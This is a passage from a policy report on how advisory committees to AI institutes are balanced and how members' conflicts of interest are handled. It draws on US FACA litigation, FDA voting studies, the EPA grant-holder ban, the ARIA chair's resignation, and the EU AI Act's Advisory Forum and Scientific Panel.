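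This approach will be harder to use against committees that agencies set up under the new GSA rules, because a court can't find that an agency departed from its balance plan if it never wrote one. The charter must still list the expertise required, so a court would have some basis for review, though very little if the charter is vague.

Murphy did not decide whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence, although the medical groups had argued that most of the new members shared the secretary's opposition to vaccines. The ruling is therefore mostly about members' competence. It would help someone challenge a panel on AI testing whose members had never tested a model, but would be less useful against a panel of excellent engineers who all worked for frontier developers.

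The judge suspended 13 of the 15 appointments and every vote that the new committee had taken. In a separate part of the ruling, Murphy also suspended a cut in the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines, which the CDC had made without properly consulting ACIP. The government appealed only the decision on the appointments. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, set out its case:

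- An appointment is not a final agency action. It changes nobody's rights until the committee gives advice and the CDC's director adopts it.
- For the same reason, an unbalanced committee does not by itself harm the doctors who sued.
- The standard for balance remains unsettled, and the judge in effect took over the job of checking each member's credentials.
- A court that finds an imbalance should suspend only as many appointments as it takes to correct it, and should leave the agency to choose replacements.

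The first two arguments would weaken FACA the most if the appeals court accepted them. ACIP is close to the best case for a challenger because its advice leads fairly directly to decisions about who pays for vaccines. Most committees' advice has no such legal effect. If nobody can challenge appointments until a binding decision follows, hardly anyone could challenge the membership of a committee that advised CAISI, which mostly publishes guidance and tests models by agreement. The medical groups can reply that Congress wrote the balance rule for advisory committees, so courts can hardly ignore the rule because a committee is advisory.

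The government's complaint about the remedy is stronger. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, some of the appeals judges had doubts about how Murphy had written the order, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law authorised blocking the appointees. ACIP had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. The medical groups' lawyer defended the order as important protection for public health.

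Suspending a committee is an awkward way to enforce balance. Suspending ACIP has an effect because the government needs its recommendations to change what insurers must cover. No law requires an AI institute to consult a committee before it tests a model or publishes the results, so an institute that lost a similar case could carry on without the advice.

### Groups outside the Act

An agency can also avoid the balance rule by taking advice from a group that FACA does not cover. Some of these exceptions are reasonable, since it would be impractical for officials to hold a public meeting every time they wanted to call an expert. But the exceptions also allow much advisory work to take place outside the committees that must be balanced.

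Subcommittees are the most common way around the rule. FACA's requirements generally do not apply to a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee. The parent has to deliberate on the subcommittee's advice; if it adopts the advice without discussion, the rules on open meetings apply to the subcommittee too. In the 1983 food-aid case, task forces of business volunteers did most of the research and drafting for the cost-cutting survey. The court held that FACA did not cover them because they reported to the executive committee and not to the government. A balanced parent committee can reject a subcommittee's work, but the evidence it sees is what the subcommittee chose to collect.

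Officials can also ask people for individual advice. GSA's rules exempt roundtables, workshops and meetings with small groups of experts, as long as the group does not meet regularly and make collective recommendations. An AI institute could hear the same advice from several developers' executives at such a meeting without having to invite anyone who disagrees.

An agency can also avoid FACA by having a contractor run the committee. FACA covers a committee that an agency "utilizes", but the courts have read this to mean one that the agency manages or controls. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the appeals court in Washington held that FACA did not apply to an expert panel on food safety, because a scientific federation had set it up and run it under a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The public therefore had no right under FACA to attend the panel's meetings, even though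 the agency had asked for the work and paid for it.

The National Academies, private bodies that often advise the government, are covered by a separate section of the Act with lighter rules. An agency may not manage or control a committee that advises it under this section, and the National Academy of Sciences must certify that it has followed the section's procedures. The advisers are therefore more independent of the agency than those on an ordinary FACA committee, which could suit an AI institute that wanted a credible review of its methods.

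Consortia whose members do research or exchange information, but don't agree on collective advice, usually fall outside the Act as well. NIST's AI consortium is one example. Statute also exempts the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve, and allows the Director of National Intelligence to exempt a committee for reasons of national security. That last exemption could become important to AI institutes because they increasingly work with intelligence agencies.

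### The DHS AI Safety and Security Board

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used another statutory exemption for its AI Safety and Security Board. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the department to create the board under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the secretary exempt a committee from FACA if the department publishes the committee's purpose and membership. In April 2024 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced 22 members, who were to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport.

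| Affiliation | Members | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Cisco, Adobe |
| Other companies | 3 | Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman |
| Civil society and research | 6 | Center for Democracy and Technology, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Humane Intelligence, Brookings, Stanford University |
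| Government | 3 | White House science office, State of Maryland, City of Seattle |

Companies therefore had 13 of the 22 seats, and nearly all of their representatives were chief executives. A business majority was defensible because private companies own much of the infrastructure the board discussed. Given how the earlier cases went, a court would probably have accepted this membership even if FACA had applied. The board also had six members from civil society and research, which made it far more varied than the 2020 policing commission.

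The board also lacked some views from within the industry. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta, then the best-known American developer releasing models that anyone can download, had no seat. Comparing the number of industry members with the number of other members would not reveal that gap.

The exemption affected openness more than balance. The board did not have to hold public meetings or release its working papers. In November 2024 DHS published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that set out what developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators should each do to use AI safely. Without minutes, outsiders can't tell whether any member argued for binding duties, or whether the companies objected.

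The board lasted about nine months. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees with immediate effect. FACA would not have prevented this, since on most committees under the Act the official being advised can also dismiss members at any time.

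## Conflicts of interest of individual members

A committee can be fairly balanced and still have members who could gain or lose money because of its advice. Conflict-of-interest rules apply to members individually. A member has a conflict when a private interest could sway their judgment, whether or not it does. Agencies regulate conflicts because they can find out who pays a scientist, but not how the scientist would have voted without the money.

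### From disclosure to exclusion

Disclosure is the mildest tool. Members tell the agency about their jobs, shares, grants and fees, and the agency may make some of this public. The agency keeps its expert, and readers can discount the advice, though they have little idea by how much.

Recusal means that a member stays on the committee but steps aside from a matter in which they have an interest. It works well for narrow interests, such as an ACRS member's tie to a single plant, and badly for interests that affect most of the agenda. Agencies differ on what recusal requires, and a member barred from voting can sometimes still join the discussion.

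A waiver is official permission to take part despite a conflict. How strict a recusal rule is in practice depends on how freely officials grant waivers and whether anyone else sees them.

A cooling-off period keeps people off a committee for a set time after they leave a company, or out of a company for a set time after they leave the committee. An exclusion rule bars anyone with a specified tie, sometimes only if the tie exceeds a certain value. The EU, for example, keeps developers' employees and contractors off its scientific panel on AI.

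### Section 208 and the two kinds of member

The main US rule is a criminal law, section 208 of Title 18 of the United States Code. It covers federal employees, including special government employees, who serve an agency for at most 130 days a year. Experts who join an advisory committee to give their own judgment are normally special government employees. They commit a crime if they take part "personally and substantially", which includes giving advice, in a "particular matter" in which they know they have a financial interest. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years if the offence is wilful.

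The interests of a member's spouse, minor children, business partners and employer count as the member's own, as do those of any organisation with which the member is negotiating about a job.

Under the ethics regulations, a "particular matter" must concern specific parties or an identifiable class, such as one industry. Advice on whether a named model passed a test would qualify, and advice on a threshold that only frontier developers could reach probably would too. General advice on national AI strategy would not.

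Officials can grant two kinds of waiver. For any employee, the appointing official can decide in advance that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. For special government employees on FACA committees, the official can instead certify that the need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. This second waiver can cover a very large interest if the agency judges its need to be great enough. The agency must release a waiver on request, with some redactions, but section 208 does not require it to publish waivers otherwise.

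The regulations also allow a special government employee on an advisory committee to advise on a matter affecting a whole class of companies, including their employer, provided that it has no special or distinct effect on the employer. There are so few frontier AI developers that almost any rule for them will affect some more than others, but an official who wanted to appoint a particular engineer from one of them could still argue that they form a class. This exemption does not cover shares the engineer owns.

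Section 208 does not apply to representative members, because they are not government employees. They speak for a group whose interest everyone knows, so it would make no sense to require, for example, that a trade union's spokesperson be indifferent to wages.

The problem is that the agency chooses whether a member serves as a special government employee or a representative. Suppose CAISI wanted an engineer from a frontier developer on a committee about test methods. As a special government employee, the engineer would have to disclose their finances and, whenever a matter affected their employer, step aside, get a waiver or fit an exemption. As a representative of "AI developers", the engineer could give the same advice without doing any of this. Readers of the committee's report might well assume the engineer was an independent expert.

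Agencies have used the "representative" label in this way. The GAO's 2004 review of advisory committees found experts serving as representatives of a scientific field. The Office of Government Ethics has told agencies that expertise alone does not make someone a representative. In 2014, the White House drew on the same distinction when it let registered lobbyists return to advisory committees as representatives, four years after barring them.

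### How conflicted members vote

Most of the evidence on votes comes from committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. These committees are unusually easy to study because they often vote in public on yes-or-no questions about one company's product.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reviewed the transcripts of 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of them. Recusals were rare, at about 1% of all appearances.

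The researchers could analyse votes at 76 meetings. Members with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than unconflicted colleagues at the same meeting. Excluding the conflicted votes would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

The effect was clearest among members with ties to a competitor of the company under review. They were 20% more likely to favour the company's drug, though one might expect them to vote against it. The result for ties to the company itself came from only 11 meetings and was too imprecise to be very informative. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the most serious ties to the company beforehand, or that members with ties to any drug firm may be well disposed towards the industry in general. If the second explanation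 is right, ending a member's consulting fees would not change that attitude.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. It separated members with ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) from those who also had ties to its competitors.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | p-value |
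|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

The comparison group is members with no such ties. Odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. If 60% of members without ties would vote for a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises that to about 69%, and one of 4.97 raises it to about 88%. Advisory boards accounted for a small share of conflicts overall, and consulting was the most common at 34%, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016).

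Ties to one firm might matter more than ties to several because a consultant with a single client depends on that client. A consultant with five can risk annoying one, and helping one may hurt the others. Hiring may also explain part of the difference in votes. A scientist who works for every firm probably has a skill they all need, whereas a company may choose its own advisory board partly from people who already like its product. Some of the difference would then predate any payment, and neither study can separate that part from the effect of the payments.

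The contrast between members with exclusive ties and those with several ties is also less certain than it looks. The figures for members with several ties imply a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 1.75, which includes the 1.49 found for exclusive ties, so members with several ties may have the same bias and the study could have missed it.

If a committee member consults for five AI developers, those ties might cancel out when the committee compares the developers' models. They would not cancel out when it decides how hard an institute should test all of the models, because all five clients could prefer lighter testing.

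More recent work has looked at ties that are harder to see. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined these representatives' ties at 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. Patient representatives who vote must follow conflict rules, despite being called representatives. At 38% of meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had money from the sponsor itself.

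Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these members voted differently, but they did find a gap in disclosure. The FDA treats such ties as a matter of appearances and can issue a separate kind of waiver for them. It has issued these waivers at 27% of meetings and never posted them. An AI committee could have the same problem if it filled its civil society seats from groups that developers fund.

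### Recusal on a panel of twelve

Suppose 12 experts advise an institute on whether to raise the score at which a cyber test triggers a warning to ministers. Three have ties to developers that want it raised, and all three vote to raise it.

| Full vote, for and against | Vote after three recusals | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8–4 | 5–4 | The proposal still passes |
| 7–5 | 4–5 | The proposal fails |
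| 6–6 | 3–6 | A tie becomes a clear defeat |

Recusing three members can reverse the result here only if the vote was 7–5 and all three voted with the majority. If one of them had dissented, the vote would become 5–4 and the proposal would still pass.

A reversal also does not show that the conflict caused the original result, because some of the three might have voted the same way without it. If 60% of members without ties vote yes, Pham-Kanter's odds ratio of 1.49 implies that each conflicted member is about nine percentage points more likely to do so. Three conflicted members then add about a quarter of a yes vote on average, and less than one vote even using the advisory-board figure. Conflicts can therefore bias members' votes even though Lurie found that no majority would have changed.

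Some votes are close, though. In February 2005, at a meeting outside Lurie's sample, an FDA panel voted 17 to 13 to keep the painkiller Bextra on the market. Ten panellists had ties to makers of that class of drug, and without them the vote would have been 8 to 12. The FDA had the drug withdrawn within two months anyway.

Counting votes also misses what members do before a vote. Many committees outside the FDA write a consensus report, and a member who drafts the section on test methods may have more influence than three silent colleagues. A recusal rule that covers only voting would do almost nothing to limit a conflicted member's influence on such a committee.

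### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone receiving an EPA research grant from its advisory committees. Pruitt said members of three committees had received $77 million in such grants over three years, and that advisers ought to be independent of the agency. His directive exempted state, local and tribal governments that received EPA money. It set no similar limit on scientists funded by the industries the EPA regulates.

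Scientists had to give up either their grants or their seats. Robyn Wilson, a risk researcher at Ohio State University, lost her seat on the Science Advisory Board and joined one of the lawsuits. Pruitt appointed Michael Honeycutt, the chief toxicologist of Texas's environmental regulator, to chair that board, and Tony Cox, a consultant whose clients had included the American Petroleum Institute, to chair the clean air committee. The GAO later found that the share of academics had dropped sharply on two of the agency's main science boards.

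Pruitt's argument had some merit, because people who rely on an agency for research money may hesitate to criticise it, and that is a fair worry about any body meant to act as a check. But a grant for studying air pollution does not normally give its holder a financial reason to want weak or strict pollution limits, and ethics rules already required recusal when a matter affected the grant itself.

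The EPA lost in three courts over the directive in 2020. In February a federal judge in New York found that the agency had not given a reasoned explanation for it, and later struck down the ban. In March the federal appeals court in Boston revived another challenge, holding that judges could review whether the policy left committees fairly balanced. In April the appeals court in Washington ruled that the EPA had not explained why it abandoned its earlier view that grants did not disqualify an adviser. The agency announced in June that it would not appeal the New York ruling.

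None of these courts held that a government may never exclude its own grant holders, so an agency with better reasons might be allowed to do so. The UK's AISI also funds outside research. If ministers barred everyone it funds from advising on its work, the rule would look like a safeguard but would exclude many of the academics who study AI safety without funding from AI developers.

### Ties to frontier developers

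Section 208 covers some of the ties common in AI much better than others. It treats an employer's interests as the member's own, but not a donor's or a customer's.

| Tie to a developer | Treatment under section 208 |
|---|---|
| Salary | Covered, because the employer's interests count as the member's |
| Equity | Covered, including shares kept after leaving; small holdings in listed companies are exempt |
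| Research grant | Covered only if the matter would directly affect the grant |
| Compute credits (free use of computers or models) | As for a grant, and easier to leave off a form about income |
| Contract to evaluate models | Covered if the matter would directly affect the member's business |
| Expected future job | Covered only once negotiations begin |

Equity may be the strongest of these conflicts. A researcher who left a developer three years ago can look independent on a list of affiliations while most of their savings depend on the developer's share price. A cooling-off period alone would not help, so the committee would also need to require the member to sell the shares or stay out of relevant matters. Some former employees may be unable to sell quickly.

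Compute credits may matter more to an academic than a consulting fee, since some experiments on large models are impossible without them. A developer can decline to renew them without giving a reason. This puts the academic under pressure much like that on an institute that needs early access to the developer's next model.

Conflicts can also push members towards strictness. A firm that sells model evaluations gains if an institute recommends more testing, and a shareholder in one developer may gain from a harsh report on its rival.

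The hope of a future job is the hardest conflict of interest to regulate, because an adviser who would like to join a developer next year has nothing to disclose and breaks no law until talks start. A ban on taking such a job for a year or two after leaving the committee would reduce the temptation, but it would also deter good candidates, since part-time advisers need other paid work.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

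A British case in 2026 tested whether recusal could deal with a senior person's tie to a frontier developer. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, much of it involving AI. He had also advised the prime minister on AI and helped build the taskforce that became AISI. The same kind of conflict could easily arise on an AI institute's board, although ARIA is not an AI institute and its chair is not an outside adviser.

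On 31 July officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and agreed in August that he could stay if he stepped aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. On 2 September Anthropic announced the job, which covered its relations with governments outside North America. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* that the company defended the arrangement by pointing out that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and on spending within programmes.

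Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the two roles "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government thought any conflict was too significant to manage through recusal. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA had a commercial licence with Anthropic and that nobody had accused Clifford of doing anything improper.

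The chair of a second committee, Liam Byrne of the Business and Trade Committee, then asked what criteria officials had used and whether the government would publish their assessment (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. McDonald (2026) explained that Clifford would remain as chair until 6 November under stricter terms:

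- Clifford would also step aside from decisions about the wider AI sector that could benefit Anthropic disproportionately.
- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic during the period.
- ARIA would report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

McDonald also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts. The letter described the August assessment but did not reproduce it or answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal.

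The new terms come close to an answer, however. Anthropic sells a general-purpose technology that many of ARIA's projects could use, so a chair who stepped aside from everything relevant would miss much of the job. The ban on partnerships also restricted ARIA itself, which had to give up possible projects because of its chair's other employer. That hardly seems sensible as a permanent arrangement, and it would suit an AI institute even less, because an institute deals with frontier developers every day.

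### The supply of experts without conflicts

Strict rules deprive committees of expertise. In *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers*, the finance professor Joseph Golec argues that drug companies seek out leading specialists to run their trials, so an agency that wants the best people may have to accept their ties to those companies. He does not think these ties have a significant effect on votes.

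Lurie and colleagues mention an FDA meeting about whether a diabetes drug damaged the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

But they also found that seven of the 16 FDA committees had conflicts in 20% or fewer of appearances, and argued that an agency willing to search can usually find people without conflicts. That argument is less reassuring for AI, because thousands of doctors treat heart disease without working for the maker of a given drug, while many of the people best able to spot a weak AI test learned to do so at one of a few frontier developers.

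Some committees can get this knowledge without giving developers' engineers a vote. The engineers can appear as witnesses, explain how a test works and answer hostile questions, then leave while others write the advice. FDA committees already hear from company staff in roughly this way. The weakness is that the members need to know enough to ask the right questions, so at least a few should have built or tested large models themselves.

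Former employees of developers are the obvious candidates for committee seats, if they have sold their shares and are not looking for another job in the industry. Government testers and academics with independent funding could fill more of the seats. A long cooling-off period would make former employees less useful as members because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly. After two years away, an engineer might be free of the old employer's influence but no longer know how it trains its models.

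## The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum: balance between interests

Conflict-of-interest rules suit a committee whose members are supposed to be impartial. The EU's AI Act also provides for an Advisory Forum, whose members openly represent interests. The Forum advises the European Commission (including its AI Office) and the AI Board, a group of representatives from the EU's member states. Its main safeguard against industry dominance is its mix of members.

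The Commission appointed 174 members to the Forum in June 2026, and a civil society group soon calculated that only about a fifth came from non-profit organisations. Whether that makes the Forum unbalanced depends heavily on which members count as non-commercial, a term Article 67 does not define.

### What Article 67 requires

The Forum's legal basis, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 67*, requires the Commission to appoint a "balanced selection of stakeholders" with recognised expertise in AI. They must include industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), civil society and academia. The membership must also balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among commercial members, SMEs and other companies.

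Article 67 is more specific than FACA, which requires balanced points of view without specifying whose. But neither sets quotas, and Article 67's two requirements can conflict. Industry, start-ups and SMEs are all commercial, so a forum with equal numbers from each of the five groups would be 60% commercial.

The rule about SMEs makes it harder for large developers to fill the commercial seats, but it does not limit the number of those seats. Small firms also have different interests. A start-up that builds products on another company's frontier model may want that company to disclose more about the model, while a small firm that trains its own models may want lighter rules for everyone.

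The Forum's powers are modest. It can prepare opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the Board, and Article 67 does not oblige either of them to reply. *The Advisory Forum* (2026), an explainer from the non-profit Future of Life Institute on artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that the Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares requests for technical standards and when it drafts the "common specifications" that can stand in for missing standards.

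The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report on its activities. That report may be its most useful check on the AI Office, because the Forum doesn't need anyone's request to write it. It could list the Forum's advice and what the Office did with it.

### A nine-month wait

The Commission invited applications on 17 July 2025, with a deadline of 14 September. Applicants needed AI expertise and a strong track record, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum* (2025). Members serve for two years, renewable once. The work is unpaid, according to a notice from the construction research network ECTP. This also affects the balance between interests, because a company can make the Forum part of its lobbyist's job, while a small charity has to take the hours from other work.

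After the deadline, applicants heard very little. On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, complaining that they had repeatedly asked for a timetable without getting a sufficient answer. The letter, published in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, argued that decisions about applying the Act were meanwhile being made mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board. Influencing those decisions required contacts and a presence in Brussels, which groups representing the people most affected by AI often lack.

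The signatories also thought the Forum should have been available to advise on changes to the Act itself, such as the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed by the Commission. EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), a statement from a network of digital rights groups, complained that discussion of the package had instead been limited to "reality checks", meetings with a small group of mostly industry representatives.

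The Commission announced the members on 1 June, less than five weeks after the letter. It may have nearly finished choosing them before the letter, so the timing doesn't show that the letter worked. The Forum first met on 19 June. When the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August, the Forum still had no chairs or rules of procedure.

### Counting the seats

The Commission chose the 174 members from more than 700 applicants. Its press release announcing them, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), adds that the selection also aimed for a balance of gender and geography and a suitable range of expertise. Neither the release nor the Commission's page about the Forum breaks down the members by type, though the page refers readers to the Commission's register of expert groups for their names. The page also doesn't break down the applicants, so an outsider cannot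 tell from it whether any shortage of non-profit members came from the selection or from who applied.

The best-known count comes from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which coordinated the April letter and has a seat on the Forum. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that 36 of the 174 members (21%) represent organisations registered as non-profit, and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest.

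Those are different categories. A trade association can be a non-profit, although it exists to promote its members' business. One forum member, Nicola Gatti, is a professor at the Politecnico di Milano, a public university. Public universities are non-commercial in the ordinary sense, but they need not be registered as non-profits. ECNL's figure could therefore be too high as a count of public-interest groups and much too low as a count of non-commercial members.

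The law is little help with borderline cases. The recital that explains Article 67, reproduced by Springlex (2024), includes in civil society the "social partners", the EU's term for trade unions and employers' organisations. An employers' federation could therefore count as civil society while representing a commercial interest. The European Commission's categories for expert groups are no better. When it sought members for an AI expert group in 2018, it put companies, universities, trade unions and consumer organisations in a single category.

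A hypothetical example shows how much the definitions matter. Suppose that 50 of the Forum's 174 members are academics, that none of them are among ECNL's 36 non-profits, and that ten of those 36 are trade associations.

| Who counts as non-commercial | Seats | Share of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered non-profits | 36 | 21% |
| Non-profits except trade associations | 26 | 15% |
| All non-profits and all academics | 86 | 49% |
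| Non-profits except trade associations, and all academics | 76 | 44% |
| Non-profits except trade associations, and half of the academics | 51 | 29% |

The same forum could look almost evenly split or badly lopsided, depending mostly on the academics. An even split would require 51 academics or other non-commercial members on top of ECNL's 36, and more if some of the 36 are trade associations.

The last row allows for academics who depend on industry money. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, an article about the 2018 group, gives the example of Andrea Renda, who was also a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies. Google, Facebook and Microsoft each paid the think tank €15,000 a year as corporate members and belonged to an AI task force that Renda chaired. Renda saw no conflict of interest, and these ties do not prove that the companies influenced anyone.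 Still, counting Renda as simply non-commercial would have left out ties that readers would want to know about. Counting academics separately and publishing who funds their work would be more informative.

Article 67 does not bar frontier developers from the Forum, although their employees are excluded from the separate scientific panel. The Commission's announcements do not name the companies it selected. A developer without a seat could still be represented through a trade association, so a list of members would not fully show who is represented.

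Five permanent members sit alongside the 174: the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI (FRA, 2026). Companies do much of the standards bodies' technical work. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

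Five seats can't change the overall balance much. The standards bodies' position is also awkward because the Commission must consult the Forum about its requests for standards, and CEN and CENELEC are among the bodies that receive those requests. They know best what a committee can write in the time available, but they also have an interest in what the Commission asks them to do.

### Co-chairs and voting

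The Forum settled its leadership at its second meeting, in Brussels on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members elected two co-chairs for two years:

- Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents the Forum's non-commercial views. Her organisation had signed the April letter.
- Catarina Santos Nunes, chief operating officer of the Portuguese data analytics company Starkdata, represents its commercial views.

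Giving each side a co-chair is a sensible protection because both sides then have equal standing in the Forum's leadership, however the seats are divided. The co-chairs can also raise the Forum's concerns with other bodies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum's leaders attended a meeting of the AI Board two days after the election.

Members also adopted rules of procedure. The Commission's announcement says these give the Forum a clear framework for making decisions, but does not state the voting rules. The Commission's standard rules for expert groups tell members to seek consensus and, if they must vote, to decide by simple majority. Outvoted members can attach their reasons to the opinion.

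That right to attach reasons would probably help the non-profits more than a higher voting threshold. Even if an opinion needed three-quarters of all 174 members, or 131 votes, the other 138 members could pass it over the objections of ECNL's 36. A published dissent would at least show the AI Office, and anyone checking the Office later, that Forum members had disagreed and why.

Much of the drafting may happen in sub-groups, which the Forum can set up as it likes. Article 67 requires balance in the Forum's membership but not in its sub-groups. A random group of 20 members would include about four of ECNL's 36, but volunteers are seldom a random sample, and companies with staff to spare could easily supply more of them. ECNL says the Forum's fairness will depend partly on the composition of its working groups.

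The AI Office may end up choosing the Forum's subjects. At the November meeting, it presented possible topics on which it wanted advice, and members discussed either AI companions (chatbots that people use for company) or AI agents in groups. These are reasonable subjects, and the Office also briefed members on its enforcement work. But if the Forum only answers the Office's questions, it could spend years giving balanced advice about AI products without examining how the Office deals with the companies that make them.

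### The Ombudsman and the Commission's expert groups

Long before the AI Act, campaigners accused the Commission of listening too much to industry. The Commission relies on hundreds of expert groups for advice on policy and draft laws. In 2010 ALTER-EU, a coalition that campaigns on lobbying, complained about these groups to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot impose them.

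The Ombudsman closed that case in December 2013. In May 2014 Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, opened a wider inquiry on her own initiative and asked the public for evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *EU Ombudsman puts Commission's corporate-dominated Expert Groups back under the spotlight* (2014) welcomed the inquiry and set out four conditions for reform, covering balance, lobbyists who sat as supposedly independent individuals, open calls for applications, and transparency.

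O'Reilly's consultation found "major deficiencies persisting" in the groups' composition and transparency, according to Agence Europe's *Ombudsman calls for more balanced and transparent expert groups*, though she acknowledged that the Commission had already done a lot to improve both. Her proposals, which EU Reporter summarised in 2015, included reducing conflicts of interest and publishing more about the groups' work. In a parallel inquiry into the Commission's agricultural advisory groups, however, she found no maladministration.

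The longest disagreement was over meeting minutes. O'Reilly wanted them to record individual members' positions, so that citizens could see what advice the Commission had received and from whom. The Commission had already told her it was unwilling to do this (Better Finance, 2016). The case record in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman opens investigation into Commission's expert groups* (2014) dates her formal recommendation to January 2016 and the closing decision to November 2017, and lists the recommendation as accepted by the Commission.

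The Forum meets some of the old demands, since the Commission held an open call and members who represent companies do so openly. Detailed minutes would help with the dispute over balance, because readers who know which members supported an opinion can judge how balanced it is without first deciding whether a professor or a trade association counts as commercial.

Article 67 governs only the Forum and does not cover advice that the Commission takes elsewhere. The Commission could appoint a balanced Forum and still rely on private meetings with industry. In 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into whether the Commission's "reality checks" follow the transparency rules for its decision-making. The Ombudsman's *EO express 02/2026* (2026) describes these checks as a new way for the Commission to seek information directly from stakeholders.

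## The EU AI Act's Scientific Panel: independence from developers

The 60 experts on the AI Act's Scientific Panel give their own judgment and may not work for a company that provides AI, whereas members of the Advisory Forum, the Act's other outside advisory body, represent particular interests. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models, and can formally warn the Office that a model is dangerous.

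The independence rule is strict about current jobs at developers but only requires panel members to disclose most other ties. The panel can issue an alert without anyone's permission, but the AI Office decides how to respond.

### The 60 members

The European Commission opened applications in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, for renewable two-year terms. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience and to show expertise in at least one listed area, such as testing models, cyberattacks or measuring the computing power used in training.

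At least four-fifths of the members, or 48, must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The European Commission's list of members has 49. That leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else, including Americans and Britons, who make up much of the workforce at frontier developers. (The rule concerns nationality and not residence, so a Swede who works in San Francisco doesn't use up one of the 12.)

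According to the Commission, most members work in academia and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Ten belong to ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers.

### Which contracts count

Article 68 of the Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's detailed rules, bars experts from being employed by a provider during their term, and from having a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

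If the quoted phrase is read as a literal ban on contracts, it would exclude almost every AI researcher in Europe, because anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts a contract with a provider. The term "provider" is also broad. It covers any organisation that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which includes thousands of small firms and could include a university.

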